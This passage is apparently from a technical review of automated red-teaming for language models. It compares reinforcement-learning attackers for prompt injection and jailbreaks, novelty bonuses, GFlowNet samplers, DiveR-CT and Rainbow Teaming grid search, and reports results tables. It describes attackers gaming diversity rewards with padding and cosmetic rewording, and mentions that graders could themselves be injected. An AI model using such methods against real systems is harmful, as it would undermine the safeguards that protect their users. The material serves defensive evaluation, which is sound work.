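The maximum is a sensible choice because an average would let an attacker return to a strategy it had used only occasionally with almost no penalty. Suppose that 5% of earlier attacks used some strategy, and a new attack has a similarity of 0.9 to those and 0.2 to the rest. Its maximum similarity is 0.9, but its average is 0.235, barely above the 0.2 of an attack unlike any earlier one. But this history covers only one goal, so an attacker could learn a fixed sequence of five styles, repeat it for every goal and still receive the bonus.

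Beutel and colleagues multiply their rewards together, while Hong and colleagues add theirs. In a simplified example, the multiplied reward is success × (1 − similarity). The additive reward starts with success and subtracts similarity twice, once for each novelty term.

| Attack | Success score | Similarity to earlier attacks | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated success | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.90 | 0.09 |
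| New success | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| New failure | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0.04 |

Both rewards rank a new successful attack highest. But the additive reward ranks a new failed attack above a repeated successful one, so an attacker that has run out of new successes would get more reward by failing in new ways than by repeating old successes. This is why Hong and colleagues warn that testers have to tune the novelty weights.

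The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5. In the table, success is the share of attacks that worked on new goals, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Success was measured with the goal's own rule for prompt injections and with OpenAI's moderation classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, for jailbreaks, which try to draw out unsafe content. Diversity is the average cosine distance between styles.

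| Attacker | Injection: style diversity | Injection: success | Jailbreak: style diversity | Jailbreak: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.78 | 2% | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on the moderation score | – | – | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | – | – | 0.21 | 69% |
| Rules and examples, no novelty reward | 0.56 | 32% | 0.31 | 89% |
| Novelty reward on the whole attack | 0.50 | 42% | 0.38 | 86% |
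| Novelty reward on style | 0.62 | 35% | 0.48 | 79% |

For jailbreaks, the style reward raised diversity from 0.31 to 0.48 and lowered success by ten percentage points. For injections, the differences between the last three rows are within the variation between runs. A clearer difference is that only the novelty-trained attackers' injections became more varied over the ten attempts.

But much of the diversity has little to do with novelty. In a smaller comparison on jailbreaks, with one run per version, the reward for resembling the example attack raised diversity considerably, while the rule-based reward barely raised it. The attacks stayed varied partly because the examples were varied. This method works well for kinds of harm that a tester or a language model can list in advance, but it doesn't particularly help with other kinds.

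The jailbreak figures also don't show that most attackers largely ignored their goals. When Beutel and colleagues counted a success only if the response met the goal's own rule, the rate was 15% for the attacker without a novelty reward and 3% for those with one. The success reward was the average of the rule's score and the moderation score, so an attacker could ignore its goal and still receive half of it. Although the attackers had thousands of different harms to pursue, they mostly produced whatever the moderation classifier would flag. This problem did not arise in the injection task, where the rule was the only success reward.

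The curious attacker also looked much worse in Beutel and colleagues' tests than in those of its inventors, Hong and colleagues. Its attacks had a higher diversity score than those of the attacker trained on moderation alone, but Beutel and colleagues found them "fairly uniform to the human eye", and its success rate varied enormously between runs. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled every attack from training, while Beutel and colleagues sampled only from the finished attacker. An attacker that moves from one narrow kind of attack to another during training produces a varied pool, even though its attacks are still narrow at the end. Testers who use novelty bonuses should therefore keep the attacks from the whole of training.

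### How attackers earn the bonus cheaply

Beutel and colleagues had already noticed that an attacker could increase its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a length penalty. Wen and colleagues show the extent of the problem by giving their attacker four diversity rewards in turn: low word overlap (BLEU), low similarity between words in context (BERTScore), low embedding similarity, and GPT-4o-mini's judgment of whether two attacks used the same strategy. The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which the target carried out the injected action.

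| Diversity reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Pairs with the same strategy, according to GPT-4o-mini | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 96% | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 63% | 100% |
| Words in context | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2% | 98% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0% | 98% |

Each reward increased novelty by its own measure, and attacks succeeded almost as often. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they often found the same underlying strategy. With the word-overlap reward, the attacker changed letter case and swapped words. With the embedding reward, it put an irrelevant question before an otherwise unchanged attack.

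A simple model shows why the irrelevant question works. Suppose an attack's embedding is the sum of one vector for its core and another for its padding, and that the vectors for unrelated texts are perpendicular. Two attacks with the same core and different padding then have a similarity of $1/(1+w^2)$, where $w$ is the length of the padding vector divided by the length of the core vector. The similarity is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long and 0.2 when the padding vector is twice as long. Removing the goal's directions, as in the style reward, doesn't help against this, because a question about something else isn't part of any goal.

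Padding can earn the attacker more reward than a truly new strategy, even if the measure scores the new strategy higher. Suppose a padded version of a familiar strategy always works and gets a novelty score of 0.5. A new strategy would score 1, but the attacker is bad at it and succeeds only 30% of the time. If the reward is success times novelty, padding earns 0.5 and the new strategy averages 0.3. Because cosmetic changes are less likely to make an attack fail, an attacker that maximises its reward will try them first.

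A novelty bonus is therefore another shaping choice. It broadens the search by the distance it measures, but can leave the search no broader, or even narrower, by other distances. The word-overlap reward pushed word overlap almost to zero, while embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The tester still has to decide what counts as a different failure, but now makes that decision in the bonus instead of the success score.

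Unlike the other measures, GPT-4o-mini had to compare strategies, but it seems to have treated a difference in subject as a difference in strategy. It labeled nearly all of the embedding-trained attacker's attacks as different from one another, although a person could see that they repeated the same core. It also found no shared strategy among the plain test instructions, before the attacker had added anything to them.

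Wen and colleagues also report that attackers trained with different random seeds sometimes settled on different strategies, which suggests a way to get variety without a novelty bonus. Several short runs may give a tester more real variety than one long run with a novelty reward, though none of these studies compared the two using equal compute.

### An entropy bonus that fades

*PISmith* has a bonus for randomness with a different purpose. Its attacker faces defences so strong that almost every early attempt fails, and ordinary GRPO then tends to fixate on the few that happened to work. The method drops the KL penalty and adds an entropy bonus, which applies only while entropy is below 0.5. The weight of the bonus depends on the average reward $\bar r$:

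$$\beta(\bar r)=0.001+0.009\times\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\quad\text{if }\bar r<0.5,\qquad \beta(\bar r)=0.001\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

The weight is 0.01 when no attacks work, 0.0055 when a quarter of attacks do, and 0.001 once at least half do. The decrease is deliberate, because an attack model doesn't have to keep its general abilities and can therefore explore hard at first, then exploit whatever it has found.

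A second mechanism multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to five. In a group of 15 attacks with one success, it raises the successful attack's advantage from 3.7 to 16.7. This speeds up learning, but it also gives an early lucky find even more influence.

Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the full method succeeded in 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The success rate fell to 57% without the multiplier, 9% without the entropy bonus, and 5% without either. The bonus was therefore essential for finding one successful strategy, but it was much less suited to finding others, because it shrinks to a tenth of its maximum as soon as half the attacks succeed, however many strategies they use. That is reasonable for a tester who only wants to know whether a defence can fail, but a tester who wants coverage would rather keep exploring at that point, because failed attempts matter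 least when the attacker is already succeeding often.

### Paying for strategies instead of wording

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, addressed these problems directly. They wanted varied prompt injections for adversarial training, and they tried to measure novelty in a description of how each attack works. The calculation has several steps:

1. A small language model, the extractor, reads each successful attack. For every strategy it finds, it writes a name, copies out the passage concerned and explains how that passage diverts the target, without mentioning the task.
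2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector of length 1.
3. An algorithm looks for a dictionary of 32 basic strategies from which it can rebuild all of these vectors, using only a few for each.
4. When a new attack succeeds, the algorithm rebuilds its explanations from the dictionary in the same way and picks out the five basic strategies that contribute most.
5. A larger language model, the grader, rates from 1 to 5 how fully those five account for the new attack. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, are the explainability score (ES).

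Step 3 is called sparse dictionary learning. With the explanation vectors as the columns of $X$, it solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies and $\Gamma$ records how much of each goes into each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises using many basic strategies at once. An attack can combine several known strategies, so a comparison with one dictionary entry at a time would wrongly treat the combination as new.

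The coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\mathrm{ES}).$$

A reworded version of a known strategy should still have an ES near 1 and receive almost no reward, while a strategy missing from the dictionary should receive a reward close to 1. Failed attacks receive no reward, however original they are, which avoids the problem with the additive bonus.

If the dictionary stayed fixed, the attacker could find one strategy outside it and receive the full bonus for repeating that strategy until the end of training. Building each new dictionary from recent attacks alone would also fail. If the attacker moved from role play to false claims of authority, the dictionary would soon contain only the second, role play would count as new again, and the attacker could keep getting the bonus by alternating between the two. He and colleagues therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 training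 steps from all the strategy records they have kept so far, plus new ones with an ES below 0.5. The threshold stops thousands of near-duplicates from crowding out rare strategies.

The attacker still has some room to repeat itself. It writes 72 attacks per step, so it can repeat a new discovery for up to 1,800 attacks before the next rebuild. It also gets no coverage reward in the first 25 steps, a tenth of the run. Old records stay, but the dictionary has at most 32 entries, so strategies have to share entries once there are more than 32 strategies. He and colleagues also tried limits of 16 and 64.

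The reward weights favour a new strategy over a reliable familiar one only if the new one succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Success has a weight of 1 and coverage 0.5. Ignoring a small reward for correct format, a familiar strategy that always works receives 1, and a completely new one that works with probability $p$ receives $1.5p$ on average, which is higher only when $p>2/3$. The algorithm normalises the two rewards separately within groups of six, but the threshold stays the same when one attack in a group tries something new and the other five use the familiar strategy. If the new attack succeeds, all six have succeeded and only the coverage reward differs, so its advantage is $0.5\times2.24=1.12$. If it fails, its advantage is −2.24. Its expected advantage is therefore zero at $p=2/3$. An attacker that has already found a reliable strategy will thus tend to neglect weaknesses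 it can exploit only occasionally.

### Explaining attacks from elsewhere

He et al. compared RL-Hammer, PISmith and their own method on 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes as training went on, and tested how well these explained ChatInject, a published set of injections that none of the attackers had seen. If an attacker keeps finding strategies that other attacks also use, its dictionary should explain those attacks increasingly well.

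| Attacker | Target | Pairs broken at least once | Successful attacks collected | ES on the unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Qwen3-4B | 33% | 4,282 | Levelled off near 0.20 |
| PISmith | Qwen3-4B | 69% | 7,132 | Flat or falling after the second dictionary |
| PIPETTE | Qwen3-4B | 71% | 8,299 | Reached about 0.60 |
| RL-Hammer | Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 1,671 | Levelled off near 0.35 |
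| PISmith | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 1,783 | Flat or falling after the second dictionary |
| PIPETTE | Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 2,112 | Reached about 0.77 |

On the grader's five-point scale, RL-Hammer's 0.20 corresponds to an average rating of 1.8 and PIPETTE's 0.60 to 3.4. Rewarding coverage didn't reduce success here, since PIPETTE broke the most pairs on both targets. The number of attacks alone can't explain the ES results, because PISmith collected far more attacks against Qwen than RL-Hammer did and its dictionary still stopped improving.

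This is the best evidence so far that a bonus can widen the range of strategies and not just the wording. It is also stronger than a measurement on the attacker's own output, because the attacker couldn't tailor ChatInject to the grader. But ChatInject is one family of attacks, which imitate the formatting of a conversation, so a dictionary could explain it well and still miss most other weaknesses. The score also comes from the same kind of extractor and grader that PIPETTE used in training, and He et al. acknowledge that they haven't checked the grader against human labels.

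The coverage reward may not be the only reason PIPETTE's attacker found more strategies. It worked on 12 task pairs per step and the other two attackers on four, so it met each pair about three times as often over the same number of steps. More contact with different tasks could by itself lead to more strategies. The paper's ablations concern how the defender was trained, and a run of the same attacker without the coverage reward would have been more useful here. RL-Hammer's standard recipe also has no diversity reward, so its low score may be weak evidence about the four rewards that Wen and colleagues tried.

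### What a strategy extractor would miss

The extractor receives the injected task and the attack but never the target's response, so it has to infer from the text why the attack worked. This is reasonable when the attack makes a false claim that the target apparently accepted. It is much harder for endings like the near-nonsense ones that AutoInject found, one of which worked on 70 task pairs. A language model asked to explain such an ending might find no strategy in it, or invent one.

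Dolly's habit of completing unfinished sentences poses the opposite problem. The weakness was in the target, and no particular phrase expressed it. An extractor would probably describe what the sentences were about and fill the dictionary with entries for a single weakness. It could also file two attacks together because both claim authority, even if they succeed for unrelated reasons. One might work because a tool in the target accepts its input without checking it, and the other because it comes late in a long conversation. The attacker would then earn nothing for finding the second cause.

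Attackers may also still be rewarded for padding. The grader is instructed to give critical components of an attack a weight of 2 and other components a weight of 1, then convert the share of the weight that the dictionary covers into a rating. Suppose an old strategy has one critical component, and the attacker adds a harmless flourish that the extractor mistakes for part of the method. The dictionary covers two thirds of the weight, which gives a rating of 2 and an ES of 0.25. The attack then earns 0.75 for coverage, although only the flourish is new. If the extractor lists the flourish as a separate strategy, the two scores of 1 and 0 average to 0.5, and the attack still earns half the bonus. Whether this happens depends on how well a 1.7-billion-parameter model distinguishes methods from decoration, and GPT-4o-mini's record with irrelevant questions gives reason for doubt.

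The extractor and grader could also be diverted, because they are language models reading text from an attacker that is learning to divert language models. He and colleagues tell the extractor to treat the attack as untrusted and never to follow instructions in it. They don't report any attack that manipulated its own novelty score, but the reward would favour one if the attacker came across it.

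Finally, the extractor is designed to leave out the task, so the dictionary contains no information about kinds of harm. This matters little when the list of injected tasks is fixed. But an attacker that can choose its own harms, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, could use 32 strategies to produce the same sort of offensive remark.

A tester can check for some of these errors, because the extractor copies out the passage it labels as the cause of the attack's success. The tester could delete that passage and run the attack again several times. If the attack succeeds just as often, the passage didn't contribute and shouldn't earn a bonus. This requires extra queries to the target, and it won't reveal whether two passages that both matter exploit the same weakness. To find that out, the tester could train a copy of the target to resist attacks with one passage and see whether attacks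 with the other still work.

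## The view that attackers should not maximise the success score

A novelty bonus reduces the reward for repetition, but the attacker still settles on whichever mix of success and apparent novelty gives the highest total. On this view, the tester should stop having the attacker maximise that total. The attacker could instead sample attacks in proportion to their scores, treat any score above a threshold as good enough, or look for the highest-scoring attack of each kind.

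### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If $R(x)$ is the reward of attack $x$, the target distribution is

$$p(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x').$$

Suppose only three attacks exist, each exploiting a different weakness, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Then $Z$ is 1.8.

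| Attack | Reward | Share under maximisation | Share under proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 0% | 33% |
| C | 0.3 | 0% | 17% |

Proportional sampling lowers the average reward from 0.9 to 0.7, but it gives a tester who draws 16 attacks a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

With a real language model nobody can compute $Z$, because the sum runs over every possible text. The usual training objective, the trajectory-balance loss, makes it a number that the attacker learns along with its weights:

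$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\left(\log Z_\theta+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\right)^2.$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes $x$, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. The loss is zero for every attack only when the attacker samples attacks in proportion to their reward.

Now suppose the attacker has collapsed and writes A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, with $Z_\theta$ already correct. For A, the expression in brackets is $\log(1.8\times0.98/0.9)\approx+0.67$, so training makes A less likely, although it has the highest reward. For C, it is $\log(1.8\times0.01/0.3)\approx-2.8$, so training makes C more likely. Plain reward maximisation does not correct the probabilities in this way. But the loss can correct the probability of C only if the attacker writes C or has it in a store of earlier attacks.

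Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, brought this method to red teaming. Their attacker was a small GPT-2 model, which they first trained on 3,003 harmful requests from public datasets. With $h(x,y)$ for a classifier's probability that the response $y$ is harmful, the reward was

$$R(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\log h(x,y)\right]\right)\cdot p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

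The second factor, the attack's likelihood under the starting model, is meant to keep attacks natural. Lee and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=1$, the target distribution is exactly the KL-penalised optimum for a reward of $\log h$, so in theory a maximiser with a KL penalty and unlimited training would produce the same mix of attacks. In practice, trajectory balance can also learn from stored attacks and from attacks sampled more randomly than usual, which makes it easier to keep learning from rare attacks it has found.

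### The temperature and the classifier

The constant $\beta$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the target distribution favours high scores. If an attack gets the same score every time, the first factor in the reward is $h^{1/\beta}$. When A, B and C are equally natural, their shares are:

| $\beta$ | A (score 0.9) | B (score 0.6) | C (score 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
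| 0.5 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.002% |

At the temperature Lee and colleagues used, proportional sampling behaves much like maximisation. If C is a serious failure that the classifier underrates, the sampler will almost never produce it. Changing the temperature changes how rare C is, but the method does not correct the classifier's score.

Averaging the logarithm of the score also penalises unreliable attacks. An attack that scores 0.9 on four responses and 0.01 on a fifth has an ordinary average of 0.72, but it counts the same in the formula as an attack that always scores 0.37. At $\beta=0.1$, the sampler should produce it about 23 times less often than an attack that always scores 0.5.

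The likelihood factor also creates a bias towards short attacks. Lee and colleagues print three attacks with nearly identical harm scores. The two longer ones have log likelihoods of about −83 and −88, compared with −26 for the short one. The gap of 57 between −83 and −26 makes the short attack more than $10^{24}$ times as likely as that longer one in the target distribution. There are far more long texts than short ones, which offsets some of this bias.

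A poor classifier steers a GFlowNet towards failed attacks, just as it does a maximiser. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, with a hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned to write requests that Llama-2-7b-chat plainly refused. The hate-speech classifier scored the four refusals shown in the paper between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard scored them no higher than 0.02.

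### A second stage of imitation

Lee and colleagues add a second stage to make the result less sensitive to these settings. They collect the attacks from GFlowNet training whose harm score and likelihood both exceed fixed limits, return to the starting model, and train it to imitate the collection. Above the limits, a higher score no longer gives an attack a larger share of the model's output. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, this stage took two hours, after almost 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

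The imitation step weights every collected attack equally, so a failure class with 5,000 collected wordings gets 50 times the weight of one with 100. A class whose attacks always score below the limit gets no weight.

To compare methods, they trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it and tried 1,024 attacks from each attacker on that model and on others. The table gives the percentage of attacks that drew a response Llama-Guard rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, averaged over five runs. REINFORCE is a basic reward-maximising algorithm.

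| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet and imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE produced almost the same attack every time. That attack worked on the training target and Mistral but failed on the other nine models in the full comparison. The attacks from the two-stage method transferred to all of them.

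The GFlowNet alone did worse on its training target than a model shown only five examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training makes successes too rare for the GFlowNet to learn from. When they varied the temperature between 0.01 and 1, the GFlowNet lost either variety or success, while the imitation stage did well across the range. The best evidence here therefore comes from a final attacker that does not sample in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet stage still seems necessary for collecting the attacks to imitate. Against Llama-2-7b-chat it collected 9,021 attacks above the limits, whereas curiosity-driven training collected none.

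For each attack method, they also trained a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 of that method's attacks. The copy trained on the two-stage attacks resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers best, and none of the other copies could withstand the two-stage attacks. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. These results are encouraging, but several of the rival training sets contained few attacks that worked or many repeats of a single one, so the test can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having effective attacks.

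### Why proportional sampling can still collapse

Kwon and colleagues found that an ordinary GFlowNet attacker could also be very repetitive. They sampled 1,024 attacks, tried each one five times, and counted it as successful if its average harm score exceeded 0.5. They grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted each group as one "unique attack". The GFlowNet succeeded with 94% of its attacks, but the successful ones fell into only about 18 groups.

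They blame a bad estimate of $Z$, which makes training unstable, and noisy scores, since the same attack can draw different responses. A third problem is that safety classifiers score gibberish at around 0.2 or 0.3. Proportional sampling is especially vulnerable to this because there is so much possible gibberish. If a million real attacks score 0.9 and a billion gibberish strings score 0.2, the gibberish should get 99.6% of the probability.

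Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, removes $Z$ by comparing attacks in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

In the three-attack example, the attacker only has to learn that A should be 1.5 times as likely as B, and B twice as likely as C. To reduce noise, the method ignores pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a set amount, such as 0.5. That excludes A and B, which differ by 0.41, but keeps A with C (1.10) and B with C (0.69), which are enough to determine all three shares. Kwon and colleagues prove that ignoring pairs doesn't change the ideal distribution as long as the remaining pairs connect every attack to every other, directly or through other attacks.

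Finally, they replace the likelihood factor with a fluency filter. It averages the log probabilities of an attack's seven least likely tokens and withholds the reward if the average is too low. An attack that passes gets no extra reward for being more predictable.

| Version | Unique attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, likelihood factor | 14 | – |
| Original loss, fluency filter | 67 | 85.8% |
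| Pairwise loss, fluency filter | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise loss, fluency filter, noisy pairs ignored | 121 | 92.2% |

Training with neither a likelihood factor nor a filter produced no successful attacks. The filter, which changes the reward rather than the loss, gives the largest improvement in the table. Replacing $\log Z$ with a simple average over each batch gave 106 unique attacks, so the pairwise loss isn't special in itself. Its advantage is that it lets the method ignore noisy pairs.

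Over three runs of the main experiment, the full method averaged 134 unique attacks at a 92.6% success rate. PPO, a standard reward maximiser, had a similar success rate but only three unique attacks. However, the number of unique attacks depends partly on how many attacks succeed. Jailbreak-R1, a ready-made attacker that Kwon and colleagues used, succeeded only 7.4% of the time but had 75 unique attacks, so nearly every success was different. Jailbreak-R1 and the full method both reached seven harm categories.

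Most of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks concerned violent crime. No method produced an attack that the classifier labelled as sexual crime, apparently because it tended to label such attacks as violent crime. A tester therefore can't tell from the category counts whether the attackers missed this category or the classifier mislabelled it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the classifier's biases in place. Still, a second classifier judged 93.6% of the attacks successful, so most don't seem to exploit a quirk of the first.

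In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-stage method with newer models, in English and Turkish. The success rate, counted much as Kwon and colleagues counted it, rose from 8% after the initial training on examples to 79% after both stages. The average similarity between attacks fell only from 0.62 to 0.54. They concede that 0.54 is high but suggest that the success rate makes up for it. That might satisfy a tester who wants working attacks, but not one who wants coverage.

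Training with LlamaGuard as the classifier instead of Qwen3Guard gave fewer successes and more variety in English, but more successes and less variety in Turkish. Ozcam and colleagues also found that the seed requests used by Lee and colleagues were mostly hate speech, with many near-duplicates. This matters because the likelihood factor carries the starting model's preferences into the target distribution.

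*Active Attacks* identifies a similar problem that embedding distance does not reveal. GFlowNet attackers could score well on that measure while staying within a few categories of harm, and three of the printed examples are rewordings of one request for somebody's home address. To address this, the method trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so that they stop earning a reward, and then restarts the attacker from its initial weights.

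### Harm as a threshold

The imitation stage treats every attack above a threshold as equally good. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) build a similar idea into the training objective in *DiveR-CT*. They argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a response with a harm score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, especially since a person might rank the two the other way round. They also object that Lee and colleagues' method depends on a set of known attacks and gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds missing from that set.

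With $N(x)$ for the novelty, entropy and KL terms together, and $\tau$ for the threshold, the attacker solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[N(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)]\ge\tau,$$

along with a similar constraint on gibberish. In practice, training adjusts a weight $\lambda$ on the harm score:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[N(x)+\lambda\left(h(x,y)-\tau\right)\right].$$

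$\lambda$ rises when the average harm score is below the threshold, so the attacker concentrates on success, and falls when the average is above it, so novelty counts for more. Suppose one attack has a harm score of 0.96 and a novelty of 0.5, while another has 0.83 and 0.6. Before subtracting the constant, the first attack earns more at $\lambda=1$ (1.46 to 1.43), and the second earns more at $\lambda=0.5$ (1.015 to 0.98).

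The constraint applies to the average score, so the method doesn't quite treat all attacks above the threshold as equal. Whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, a higher score still increases the reward, and a failure class that the classifier underrates remains at a disadvantage. The threshold stops the pressure for higher scores once the average is high enough. An attacker can also meet a threshold of 0.7 by succeeding completely 70% of the time and failing otherwise, and the measured success rates do follow the thresholds closely.

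The novelty term differs from the one in curiosity-driven training, which compares each attack's embedding with the average of everything written before. DiveR-CT compares it with the 16 most similar earlier attacks only:

$$B(x)=-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{N}_{16}(x)}\cos\left(\phi(x),\phi(x')\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $\mathcal{N}_{16}(x)$ is the set of those neighbours. Like the maximum in Beutel and colleagues' style reward, this penalises an attacker for returning to an occasional strategy, which an average over a long history barely does. Zhao and colleagues saw curiosity-driven attackers drift in a single direction by repeating such outliers.

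They compared the two methods at matched success rates, over three runs each, against a GPT-2 chatbot. An attack succeeded if a classifier gave the chatbot's response a harm probability above 0.5. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different attacks in a collection, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | Attack success rate | Average embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
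| Curiosity-driven | 87% | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven | 44% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT's attacks were more varied at every level. Their average distance was only slightly greater, but their Vendi score was about 45% to 55% higher. Part of this increase comes from the new novelty term. A curiosity-driven attacker with that term added had a 48% success rate and a Vendi score of 0.102, a little under half of the way from the 0.083 scored without the term to DiveR-CT's 0.128. The threshold probably accounts for much of the rest.

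The threshold has a practical advantage with well-defended targets. Against Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, the fixed weights of curiosity-driven training made success rates drop steeply, because the attacker could get more reward from novelty than from rare successes. DiveR-CT raised $\lambda$ until the attacks worked. At matched success rates on the training classifier, its attacks also scored higher on a classifier not used in training, which suggests that it exploited fewer of the training classifier's errors.

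All these diversity figures measure embeddings or wording, and the attacker trains on closely related quantities. A change of classifier gives a hint about failure classes. When Zhao and colleagues trained with Llama-Guard-2, which covers more topics, DiveR-CT began to find attacks about cybersecurity, which no method had found with the old classifier. The maximising attackers didn't find them even with the new one. It seems that finding these attacks required both a classifier that covered them and an attacker that did more than maximise its score.

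### One winner in each cell of a grid

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computing and keeps a collection of good solutions that differ in chosen ways. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to language models with a ten-by-ten grid. One axis lists categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each cell holds one attack, and the search repeats these steps:

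1. The program picks a random attack from the grid and a different cell to fill, with a preference for cells whose current attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to suit the new cell's risk category, then its style.
3. A filter discards the result if it overlaps too much in wording with the original.
4. The target answers, and a judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current attack drew. The attack with the more harmful answer stays.

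The search doesn't change any model's weights. A new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell, so a mediocre attack on a hard category can survive even if another cell holds a far better one. The search also uses attacks from one cell as starting points for attacks in others, and it performed worse when Samvelyan and colleagues removed this step.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4, which was not used in the search, classified about 92% of the 100 attacks in the grid as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98% for two less protected models.

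A full grid does not guarantee 100 different weaknesses. Without the wording filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but near-identical attacks filled many cells and the overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. One trick that works for every kind of harm can spread across the whole grid. The filter discards copies with similar wording, but not the same trick reworded. The search also never checks that an attack belongs in its cell, since the program assigns the label before the rewriting model runs. The role-play cell might therefore contain an attack that succeeds for a reason other than role-play.

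Quality-diversity researchers call the share of filled cells "coverage", but this matches coverage in the sense used here only if each cell corresponds to exactly one failure class. People choose the categories before the search begins, and their choice now determines the bias. If two weaknesses both involve fraud and role play, they fall into the same cell, and the search keeps only the one the judge scores higher. This grid has no cell for a weakness that appears only late in a long conversation, so nothing directs the search towards it.

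The judge still affects which cells appear to contain failures. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 attacks for 100 specific harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of four responses was harmful. Llama Guard found 66 successes, while the benchmark's own classifier found eight.

Newer methods still depend on how the designer chooses to group attacks. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by strategy and encoding, which makes the results easier to read but narrows the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) has no preset grid and sorts attacks into "species" by how compatible their texts are. The bias then depends on how the program compares texts, and adding irrelevant padding to an attack might be enough to make it count as a new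 species.

### What each method asks of the designer

| Method | What the designer chooses | How a real failure class can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | Success score, temperature, fluency measure, seed attacks | It scores low, or few wordings of it exist |
| DiveR-CT | Success score, threshold, measure of distance | It scores low, or its attacks resemble earlier ones |
| Rainbow Teaming | Categories on each axis, judge, wording filter | It fits no cell, or shares a cell with a failure the judge prefers |

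Suppose that attack C in the three-attack example, which scores 0.3, is a serious failure that the judge underrates. A GFlowNet produces C 17% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about once in 60,000 attempts at 0.1. With DiveR-CT, C starts $0.6\lambda$ behind A but can catch up if it differs enough from earlier attacks. Rainbow Teaming keeps C if no higher-scoring attack turns up in its cell, and discards it if A belongs in the same cell.

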